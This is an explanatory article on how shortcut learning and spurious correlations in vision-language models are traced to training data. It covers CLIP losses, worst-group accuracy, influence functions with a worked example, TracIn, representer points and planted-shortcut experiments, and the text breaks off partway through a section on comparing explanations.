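# Tracing spurious correlations in vision-language models to their training data

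## What a spurious correlation is and what it means to trace one to training data

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model trained on large collections of images with accompanying text. Some VLMs are encoders, which turn an image or a sentence into a list of numbers so that software can compare the two. Others are larger systems that write text about an image. Both kinds pick up patterns that their developers did not intend them to learn. For example, cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a model can do well at recognising cows by recognising grass, but it may then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

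A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between a cue (such as grass) and an answer (such as "cow") that does not hold where people use the model. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that the model has learned and relies on. Tracing a shortcut means finding the training data that caused the model to learn it. Researchers have worked on this since 2017, first with ordinary image classifiers and later with vision-language models. A developer who knows which data caused a shortcut may be able to repair the data, or at least judge where the model will fail.

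### How the models learn

Much of this research uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained the two encoders on batches of 32,768 pairs. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers the similarity between that image and the other 32,767 captions in the batch. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a batch of N pairs it is

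$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for image i and $y_i$ the vector for its caption, both scaled to length one, so $x_i\cdot y_i$ is their cosine similarity. The learned number t sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct caption for image i among all N captions, and the right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the correct image for caption i. The loss is zero for perfect matching and about 10.4, the natural logarithm of the batch size, for uniform guessing in a batch of 32,768.

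The model can lower this loss by using any visible property that helps it pick out the right caption. If one photograph in a batch shows a cow in a meadow and the rest show kitchens, cars and city streets, the green of the meadow is enough to find the caption with "cow" in it. The formula does not separate the animal from its surroundings. The loss also counts every other caption in the batch as a mismatch, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call "noisy and imperfect". Two cow photographs in one batch therefore count as mismatches for each other's captions, and the model has to tell them apart by something other than the presence of a cow, such as the place where it stands. A representation of grass inside CLIP is therefore not a fault in itself, but it becomes a problem when the model uses grass as a substitute for the cow.

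CLIP can classify images without any training for the task, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes one sentence per category, such as "A photo of a cow." and "A photo of a camel.", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The image encoder does the same for the picture, and CLIP picks the category whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Shortcuts are harder to trace in this setting because there is no folder of training images labelled "cow" to inspect. CLIP's associations with the word come from the pictures that appeared with it, and with related words, across 400 million captions.

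VLMs that generate text add a language model. In the common design that Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, describe, a vision encoder converts the picture into vectors, a small connector network translates these into the input format of the language model, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$P(y_0,\dots,y_n\mid v,x)=\prod_{i=0}^{n}P(y_i\mid v,x,y_0,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

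Here, v stands for the image tokens, x for the tokens of the user's prompt, and y for the tokens of the answer. Each word of the answer depends on the words before it as well as on the image, so a model can complete "a cow standing on green" with "grass" from its knowledge of language alone. Developers usually train the vision encoder first, then the connector, then all parts together on examples of instructions and answers, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning. Each stage has its own data, and a shortcut may come from any of these datasets.

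Vision-language models differ in how much of their encoder's early training they preserve. LLaVA-1.5 keeps a CLIP encoder frozen, whereas Qwen2.5-VL trains its encoder jointly with the language model (*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Qwen3-VL's developers started from a published SigLIP 2 encoder and trained it further (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). SigLIP, proposed by Zhai and colleagues, is a variant of CLIP whose loss scores each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added captioning and self-supervised objectives. All nine top-ranked combinations of encoder and language model in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) use SigLIP 2. The leading encoders thus still learn partly by matching images to captions,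 but a method that assumes CLIP's exact loss needs adapting before it applies to them.

### Kinds of misleading cue

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. The tagger labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and no animal. The paper also tested a classifier on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. After training on pictures from ten locations, the classifier got 19.06% of test images wrong at those locations and 41.04% wrong at nine new ones. Lighting changed along with the scenery, so background may not account for the whole increase. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found background shortcuts in CLIP too. One version recognised 97.62% of ice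 bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass.

A cue can also be a second object. *RAVL* (Varma, Delbrouck et al., 2024) gives the example of a VLM fine-tuned on animal pictures in which butterflies mostly appear with flowers. The model may associate the word "butterfly" with the flowers. It will then do badly on butterflies without flowers and on other animals with flowers.

Acquisition artifacts are traces of how an image was made or processed. The best-known case is a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but worked much less well at hospitals outside its training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the model had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that staff place in the corner of the scan. This helped it predict pneumonia because the share of patients with the disease differs between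 hospitals. Models for detecting COVID-19 had a similar weakness. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that they lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from a different source.

The correlations involving the metal token and the grass have different origins. Cows live on grass, so even a perfectly representative collection of photographs would contain that correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls such correlations world-induced. It calls a correlation sampling-induced when it results from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird photographs in a dataset carry a photographer's signature.

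Calling a correlation "spurious" is also partly a judgement. In statistics the word means non-causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found very few machine-learning papers that relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a human would not use it, or it could do harm. The definition given above is based on failure on new data, so whether a correlation is spurious depends on where the model will run. For example, grass may be a harmless cue for a model used with a camera fixed above a single pasture.

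### The cow example in numbers

Suppose that a model correctly identifies 95% of cows on grass and 60% of cows elsewhere. On a test set where 97% of the cows stand on grass, its accuracy is

0.97 × 95% + 0.03 × 60% = 93.95%

On a test set with 70% of the cows on grass, the same model scores

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% = 84.5%

The model is the same in both lines. Average accuracy depends on both the model's behaviour and the composition of the test set, and a test set drawn from the same source as the training data will usually have the composition that gives the higher accuracy.

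Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, so it doesn't depend on the mix of subgroups in the test set. Here it is 60% under either mix. Computing it requires defining the groups, normally by combining the class with the suspected cue, as *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) does in its formal definition. A full test of the cow model would also include other animals on grass, since a model that relies on grass should mistake some of them for cows.

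The measure has practical limits. In a test set of 2,000 cows at the 97:3 mix, 1,940 stand on grass and 60 do not. The model makes 97 errors on grass and 24 elsewhere, so four in five of the 121 failures show a cow on grass, and a developer who reads through them may never suspect the background. The 60% accuracy away from grass is also estimated from only 60 photographs, so its standard error is about six percentage points. Nor does the 35-point gap prove that grass is the reason, because cows away from grass may be smaller in the frame or half hidden behind a fence. A cleaner test is to put the same cow on a different background and see whether the model's answer changes.

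### Looking for grass inside the model

A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it turns an image's pixels into an answer. A concept is a property, such as "grass", that can be read from these activations.

One way to test whether a model's activations encode a concept is to fit a linear classifier to them, called a linear probe. A researcher takes, say, 1,000 photographs with and without grass, records the activation vector h for each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that $w\cdot h+b$ is positive for grass and negative otherwise. If the probe sorts new photographs correctly, the activations contain information about whether grass is present. Radford and colleagues used linear probes on whole benchmark categories to compare the quality of CLIP's features with those of other image models.

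A probe finds only what the researcher already thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a second network, which rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_k z_k d_k$$

Each $d_k$ is a fixed direction in the dictionary, and each $z_k$ is the strength of that direction in a given image. Nearly all the $z_k$ are zero. A photograph of a cow in a meadow might be represented as 2.1 times one feature, 1.7 times another and 0.4 times a third, out of thousands. Each feature in the dictionary is called a latent. If a latent is active almost only on pastures, lawns and football pitches, a researcher will probably name it "grass". That name is an interpretation, and the latent may also be active on something that isn't grass, such as a green carpet.

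Neither tool shows that the model uses a concept it represents. CLIP should represent grass, at least to match images with captions about lawns, so a probe would find that concept even if the model recognised every cow by its shape.

### Three separate questions

An investigator who suspects a shortcut can ask which part of the input mattered, which concept inside the model mattered, and which training data produced the dependence. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that different research communities developed methods for these questions largely in isolation. The methods are still much alike, in that they remove something and measure the change, or estimate the change using gradients or a linear approximation.

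Input attribution scores the pixels, patches or words of one input. In the simplest version, the researcher covers a region with a grey square and records how far the score for "cow" falls. If it falls more when the square covers the grass than when it covers the animal, that one prediction relied on the grass. Many faster methods skip this step, but according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most attribution methods, including all those based on gradients, measure association and not the effect of changing the feature. None of these methods provides information about the training images.

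To test whether a concept carries the shortcut, the researcher changes the model's activations, for example by setting the grass latent to zero and running the rest of the model. If the model still answers "cow" for cows on grass but no longer does so for empty meadows, the latent carried the shortcut.

Training-data attribution concerns the data. It estimates how the model's behaviour would change if given training examples were removed or reweighted. Let m be some measure of that behaviour, such as the 35-point gap between cows on grass and cows elsewhere. The effect of a group of examples G in the training set D is

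$$\Delta(G)=m(D)-m(D\setminus G)$$

where $m(D\setminus G)$ is the value after training again without G. If the gap shrinks from 35 points to 12, those examples accounted for 23 points of it. Counterfactual retraining means carrying this out in full, and it is the reference against which researchers check cheaper estimates. The choice of G matters a great deal. When ten thousand similar pasture photographs teach the same link, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, and scores for single images can make all ten thousand look innocent.

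A model may not rely on a spurious correlation that is present in its training data. Finding grass in 97% of cow photographs establishes a spurious correlation, but a model trained on those photographs may still have learned to recognize the cow. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this gap with pictures of stars and moons in which shape, size and position all predicted the right answer. A simple fully connected network learned position, but they note that a convolutional network trained on the same data could not have taken that shortcut, because of its design. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives several reasons why models often take the shortcut, including that the cue can be easier to learn or less noisy than the intended feature. These are tendencies, so whether a particular model relies on a particular cue still has to be tested.

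Proving that a model relies on a spurious correlation does not identify its source. Suppose a background-swapping test shows that a text-generating VLM relies on grass to identify cows. The model may have learned this from the encoder's image-text pairs, from sentences about grazing in the language model's training text, or from the later instruction examples. Even within a single dataset, the cause may be too many images of cows on pasture or too few captioned images of pasture without cows. These causes have different remedies, and a ranking of existing training images cannot include images missing from the dataset, such as cows on beaches.

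The pneumonia study is a rare early case in which researchers traced a correlation to its source, though in classifiers simpler than VLMs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used scans from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. A model could identify the hospital from the scans, since a network trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of scans from either place. The pneumonia model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new scans from them but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

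The difference in pneumonia rates was therefore a likely cause. To test it, Zech and colleagues assembled training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. The model trained with equal rates performed consistently on the Indiana scans. The model trained with a tenfold difference did better than the balanced model on scans from the two training hospitals, but not on the Indiana scans. The imbalance had made the model depend on which hospital a scan came from. The experiment does not show which individual scans mattered most, and Zech and colleagues say they could not fully assess how else the hospitals differed.

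Researchers can sometimes train a new model for every cohort, but this is impractical for large VLMs. The largest vision-transformer version of CLIP took 12 days to train once on 256 graphics processors, and any of the 400 million examples in its training set could be removed to test its effect. Most attempts to trace a shortcut in a VLM therefore start by estimating the effect of training examples. The oldest such method in modern machine learning is the influence function, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of slightly reweighting one example without retraining the model.

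## Influence functions and the first searches for dataset artifacts, 2017 to 2021

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation changes a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning. It used derivatives of the trained model to estimate how the loss on one test input would differ if one training example had been left out.

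### Deriving the influence function

Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the training examples, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ the loss on example z. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. At the minimum all the slopes of R are zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$.

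Now give one training example z a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new best parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimise $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$, and the slopes are zero there too:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

For a tiny $\epsilon$ the parameters move by only a tiny amount $\delta=\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$. A first-order expansion around the old parameters gives

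$$\nabla R(\hat\theta)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)+\left[H+\epsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\delta\approx 0$$

H is the Hessian of R, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move. The first term is zero. The term with both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ is a product of two tiny quantities and can go. This leaves

$$\delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

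Giving z more weight therefore shifts the parameters to reduce the loss on z, and the inverse Hessian sets the size of the shift. The shift is small in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because moving that way would greatly increase the loss on the other examples.

The last step converts the shift into a change in test loss. By the chain rule, this means multiplying by the gradient of the loss on the test input:

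$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The influence $I(z,z_{\text{test}})$ is the change in test loss per unit of extra weight on the training example $z$. Every training example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, which changes the test loss by approximately $-\frac{1}{n}I(z,z_{\text{test}})$.

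A positive $I$ means that more weight on z raises the test loss. Koh and Liang call such an example harmful and one with a negative $I$ helpful. Both words refer to one test input, and the same photograph can help with one and harm another. Many later papers reverse the sign so that a positive score means helpful. The worked example below avoids the problem by giving the change in test loss after removal, so a negative number means that the loss falls when the image goes. (The quantity $\Delta(G)$ in the previous section has the opposite sign, since it subtracts the value after removal from the value before.)

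For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by approximating the vector $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ through repeated products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They then take the dot product of the result with the loss gradient of each training example. The vector needs to be approximated only once per test input, regardless of the number of training examples.

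The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Regularised logistic regression satisfies these conditions, but neural networks don't, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that their Hessians are not even invertible. The usual fix, damping, adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to H. Koh and Liang tried this on a very small convolutional network, with 2,616 parameters, that had not finished converging. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes after retraining. In larger networks, the estimates can differ from retraining because of non-convexity, random initialisation and the way optimisation proceeds, according to Zhu and Cangelosi's review, *Revisiting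 Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025).

### A shortcut in ten photographs

In a simple example, a model's only input is the background of a photograph, encoded as g, which is +1 if the photograph shows grass and −1 if it doesn't. The target y is +1 for a cow and −1 for anything else. The model's score for "cow" is wg, where w is its only parameter, and the loss is half the squared error, $\frac12(y-wg)^2$.

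In nine of the ten training images, y equals g, so they show cows on grass or other things away from grass. In the tenth, y and g differ, as with a cow on a road. Since g² is always 1, the loss on each image equals $\frac12(yg-w)^2$, and the best w is the average of yg, which is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The model has learned the shortcut, so it gives a cow on a beach a score of −0.8 where the target is +1, for a loss of ½ × 1.8² = 1.62.

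The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every image, so H = 1. The gradient is w − yg, which comes to −0.2 for each of the nine agreeing images and +1.8 for the exception. It is also +1.8 for the beach cow. Removing one agreeing image should therefore change the test loss by

$$\tfrac{1}{10}\times1.8\times(-0.2)=-0.036$$

and removing the exception should change it by 1/10 × 1.8 × 1.8 = +0.324. In a model this small, the exact answers are easy to get by computing w again without the images in question.

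| Images removed | Estimated change in test loss | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| One agreeing image | −0.036 | −0.040 |
| The exception | +0.324 | +0.380 |
| Four agreeing images | −0.144 | −0.231 |
| All nine agreeing images | −0.324 | −1.620 |

The estimates are good for single images. But ranking the ten images by the size of their scores puts the only photograph that works against the shortcut above the nine from which the model learned the shortcut, with nine times the score of any of them.

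This is partly because the gradients of all training examples add up to zero at the minimum, so the influence scores for any test input do too. When many images push one way and a few push the other, the few must have larger scores. In this model, with the earlier cow example's 97:3 mix, each exception's score would be about 32 times the size of each agreeing image's.

### Outliers and groups

Something similar happens with real models. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) collected the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images, using a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The lists' 50,000 entries included only 4,869 different images. These were mostly images that were hard for the model to classify, and it gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.511. *RelatIF* proposed dividing each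 score by how much the example shifts the model as a whole. The lists then contained 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.928. In the ten-photograph model, this correction would remove the exception's lead by making all ten images tie at 1.8, but the investigator would still have to check the signs of the scores to see which images taught the shortcut.

A large influence score points to the source of a problem when only a few training examples cause it, rather than thousands of similar pasture photographs. Koh and Liang created such a case with a model that predicted hospital readmission from the records of 20,000 diabetic patients. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been, so that three of the remaining four were readmissions, and the model then made wrong predictions for many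 children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature marking a patient as a child. But for one misjudged child, the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients.

The obvious remedy is to add up the scores of a group, but the sum can be far from the group's true effect, as the last two rows of the table show. The estimate for removing four agreeing images still uses ten as the number of training images, although only six are left, so it puts the new w at 0.72 instead of 0.667. When all nine are removed, the estimate is a fifth of the true effect. Koh and Liang had left open how to measure the effect of a whole subpopulation, such as the patients of one hospital.

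In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested whether summing the influence scores of individual examples predicts the effect of removing them as a group. They used logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset, they formed 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, many made up of similar examples, and retrained the model without each group. The summed scores ranked the groups' effects in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often far off. The sums usually underestimated the actual effect, though for test loss this held only for groups whose removal raised the loss. Removing pasture photographs lowers the loss on a photograph of a cow on a beach, so an investigator can't treat their summed score as a lower bound on the effect of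 removing them.

Ranking examples by their individual scores can also miss the most influential group. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) gives a case in linear regression where the two points with the largest individual effects are not the pair with the largest joint effect. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) likewise shows that picking the top-ranked examples can leave out members of the most influential set.

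*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) partly corrects this error by updating the Hessian separately for each removed example and then adding the results. Again in logistic regression, the rescaled estimates followed actual retraining much more closely than ordinary influence did across image, text and audio data. The theory assumes that different examples affect the model in nearly unrelated directions. Near-identical pasture photographs violate this assumption, and in the ten-photograph model the corrected estimate for four images is −0.16, still well short of −0.231.

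### Two methods that avoid the Hessian

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the model through training. Each time the training algorithm uses an example z, it changes the parameters by a small step, and the step changes the loss on the test input z′. To a first approximation the loss falls by the step size times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds these products up. In practice developers save only occasional copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and the method uses those:

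$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the parameters at checkpoint i and $\eta_i$ is the step size. A positive score means that training on z lowered the loss on z′. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

The ten photographs show why the choice of checkpoint matters. If training starts at w = 0, the product of gradients with the beach cow is −1 for every agreeing image and +1 for the exception. All ten count equally, so the nine outweigh the one. By the time w reaches 0.8, the products are −0.36 and +3.24, and the exception dominates as before. An early checkpoint thus captures the shortcut while the model is still learning it. Garima and colleagues also found that checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast were more informative than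 evenly spaced ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may still make the estimate less accurate. Even the full version is idealised because it credits examples one at a time, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that nobody trains large models on single examples.

Garima and colleagues argue that removing one example is a poor test of its influence when the data contain near copies. Their method, TracIn, credits every copy each time training uses it. This suits a shortcut spread over thousands of photographs, but the score describes the actual training run and doesn't estimate how the model would behave if trained without those photographs.

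Representer points come from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, and they break down the model's score for a class instead of its loss. Suppose that training penalises large weights in the last layer, with strength $\lambda$, and stops where all slopes are zero. The last layer's weights are then a weighted sum of the training examples' features, and the score for a test input t is

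$$\Phi(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,f_i^{\top}f_t,\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial\Phi_i}$$

where $f_i$ and $f_t$ are the features that enter the last layer. A training image contributes a lot if it resembles the test image in these features and if the loss on it still depends strongly on its score. Yeh and colleagues used this to examine an antelope that a model had labelled a deer. The images that most suppressed the "antelope" score showed antelopes together with other animals, and carried the label of the other animal. This is close to the second-object cues of the previous section, and the negative contributions were what revealed it.

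Representer points are fast to compute, but as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes, they use only the final layer's representation, whereas influence functions can cover the whole model. If an encoder learned to confuse pasture with cattle during its earlier training, representer points for a classifier added on top won't trace the error to the encoder's training data.

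All three methods owed much of their early reputation to finding mislabelled examples. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of CIFAR-10's training images wrong labels, then used each method to rank every training image by its influence on the model's loss on that same image. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and for representer points. But mislabelled images are exceptions, so finding them is weak evidence that a method can find the ordinary images from which a model learns a shortcut.

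### Artifacts in language data

The first systematic searches for shortcuts with these tools used text. Language researchers call a spurious correlation in a dataset an artifact, particularly if it comes from the way people wrote or labelled the examples. One well-known artifact appears in training data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When the second sentence repeats words from the first, it often does follow, so a model can do well by counting shared words.

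Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to BERT, a pretrained language model, after fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples per task. They first tested the influence scores by removing training examples and retraining the model. In natural language inference, removing the 10% of examples that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence in it by 11.62% on average, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.13%. In sentence sentiment classification, confidence fell by 6.00% when the most supportive examples were removed and by 1.67% when random ones were. The highest-ranked examples therefore did affect the model's predictions, at least as a group.

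They then took test pairs from HANS, a diagnostic dataset in which the first sentence always contains every word of the second, but the second follows from the first in only half the cases. In one pair, the first sentence said in the passive voice that a secretary had encouraged a manager, and the second said the same in the active voice. The most influential training examples also paired sentences with overlapping wording, including one that repeated the same sentence, though they had nothing to do with offices or encouragement.

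Han and colleagues plotted each training example's word overlap against its influence score and fitted a quadratic curve. If the examples with the strongest influence in either direction have the most overlap, the curve bends upwards and its quadratic coefficient is positive. The average coefficient was 3.28 × 10⁻³ for HANS pairs where the model predicted that the second sentence follows from the first, and 0.65 × 10⁻³ for 50 ordinary pairs. When they inserted "not" into the second sentence, the coefficient for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53 (× 10⁻³), while the one for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27. They concluded that the overlap and negation artifacts compete.

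This reading is complicated by HANS pairs where the model predicted that the second sentence does *not* follow, because their coefficient was practically the same, at 3.30 × 10⁻³. Han and colleagues take this to mean that the model still recognised the overlap in those cases. It could also mean that high-overlap training pairs get large scores because they resemble the test pair, whether or not the model uses that resemblance. Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding an artifact among the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model used it. Someone also has to suspect word overlap before they can plot the curve.

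### Combining influence with input attribution

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, tried to reduce this dependence on a prior guess. A list of influential training examples doesn't show what they have in common, and input attribution covers only the test input. Their method, training-feature attribution, marks the words that make a training example influential. One version takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to the training example's words, a quantity that Koh and Liang had already derived. To save computation, they used only BERT's last layer, and they replaced the plain influence function with either Barshan and colleagues' relative influence or a simple measure of similarity between examples.

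Their first test used film reviews that contain a numerical rating such as "8/10". Replacing the rating with one from the opposite end of the scale flipped 38% of predictions, so the model relied on it. Input attribution placed a rating among its top five words for 64% or 78% of reviews, depending on the variant. Relative influence never did so when every word of the retrieved reviews counted equally, while the combined methods did so for 48% to 99% of reviews.

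On the word-overlap artifact, the versions built on similarity highlighted a shared word in 71.6% and 80.9% of cases, compared with 37.9% and 39.5% for those built on relative influence. Retrieving examples by similarity thus worked better than retrieving them by their estimated effect on the model. This is useful for discovering artifacts, because similarity takes little compute to calculate. But similarity alone is not evidence that the retrieved examples caused the behaviour.

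The method also found previously unreported artifacts. In a dataset of offensive tweets, the words behind the misclassifications included "you", "is", "@" and the exclamation mark. Masking each of these flipped between 7.6% and 13.6% of predictions, compared with 1.8% for a random word. In a set of yes-or-no questions, a model seemed to react to the form "Is X the same as Y?". When Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed "the same as" to "different from", every answer should have flipped, but only 23% did. These changes to the input provided evidence that the suspicious patterns were shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, also finds artifacts in the data and then tests which of them the model relies on.

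Pezeshkpour and colleagues also gave the tools to nine graduate students and asked them to find words planted in film reviews. With influential examples alone, the students found 3.7% of the planted words, and most gave up early. They found 31.6% with input attribution and 47.0% with the two combined. The sample is small, but single planted words are about the easiest artifacts to find, so the 3.7% result is more informative than the higher ones. Later work, such as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), applies the combined method to images, marking regions instead of words.

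Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider the biggest caveat to be that their method needs a good validation set, meaning test inputs on which the artifact causes the model to err. In the example of the ten photographs, the loss for a cow on grass is only 0.02. Removing an agreeing image would raise it by an estimated 0.004, and removing the exception would lower it by an estimated 0.036. Without such inputs, an investigator who tested only cows on grass would therefore see the exception ranked as the most harmful image in the training set. Deleting it would move w from 0.8 to 1 and make the shortcut complete.

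## Testing whether training examples reveal a shortcut nobody suspects, 2022 onward

The early searches for dataset artifacts began with a hint. Han and colleagues already suspected word overlap when they chose their test sentences, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues needed test inputs on which the artifact caused errors. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested what explanations reveal without such a hint. In its motivating example, an engineer receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

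An engineer who suspects the tag can add it to some X-rays and see whether the model's answers change. *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis by Adebayo (2022), describes two options if she has no particular cue in mind. She can list possible cues and test each one, which works only if the real cue is on the list. Or she can look at explanations for ordinary images and hope that something looks wrong. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that some methods automate part of this search, for example by clustering the heatmaps that input attribution produces.

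### Planting a shortcut in X-rays and dog photographs

Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers on three tasks: sorting hand radiographs into five age groups, from infancy to after puberty (12,282 training images); grading arthritis in knee radiographs from 0 to 4 (5,778 training images); and telling ten dog breeds apart.

The researchers created a shortcut by altering the training images of a single class. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH" or vertical stripes, or blurred the background. In the hand radiographs, for example, they put the tag on the pre-puberty images. The tag has nothing to do with a child's age, but in this training set it perfectly predicted the pre-puberty class.

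A model can ignore even a perfect cue, so they also measured whether each model relied on it. Their spurious score is

$$SC=P\big(\hat y(\tilde x)=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here x is an image without the cue, $\tilde x$ is the same image with the cue added, $\hat y$ is the model's prediction and j is the class that had the cue in training. Suppose a model places 1,000 untagged hand images in age groups other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag moves 900 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9.

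Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. A model that changed its answer for half of the images would belong to neither group, so the experiments cover only strong shortcuts, which are presumably the easiest to find.

### Three ways to compare explanations

Three measures then evaluate the explanations from the two kinds of model. The known-signal measure compares the shortcut model's explanation for an image containing the cue with an ideal explanation that points only to the cue, so high similarity is good. The cause-for-concern measure compares the two models' explanations for ordinary images. High similarity is bad here, because an inspector who sees only ordinary images would have no reason to suspect the shortcut model. The false-alarm measure compares the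 two models' explanations for images containing the cue. If they are similar, a normal model can look as if it relies on a cue that it ignores.

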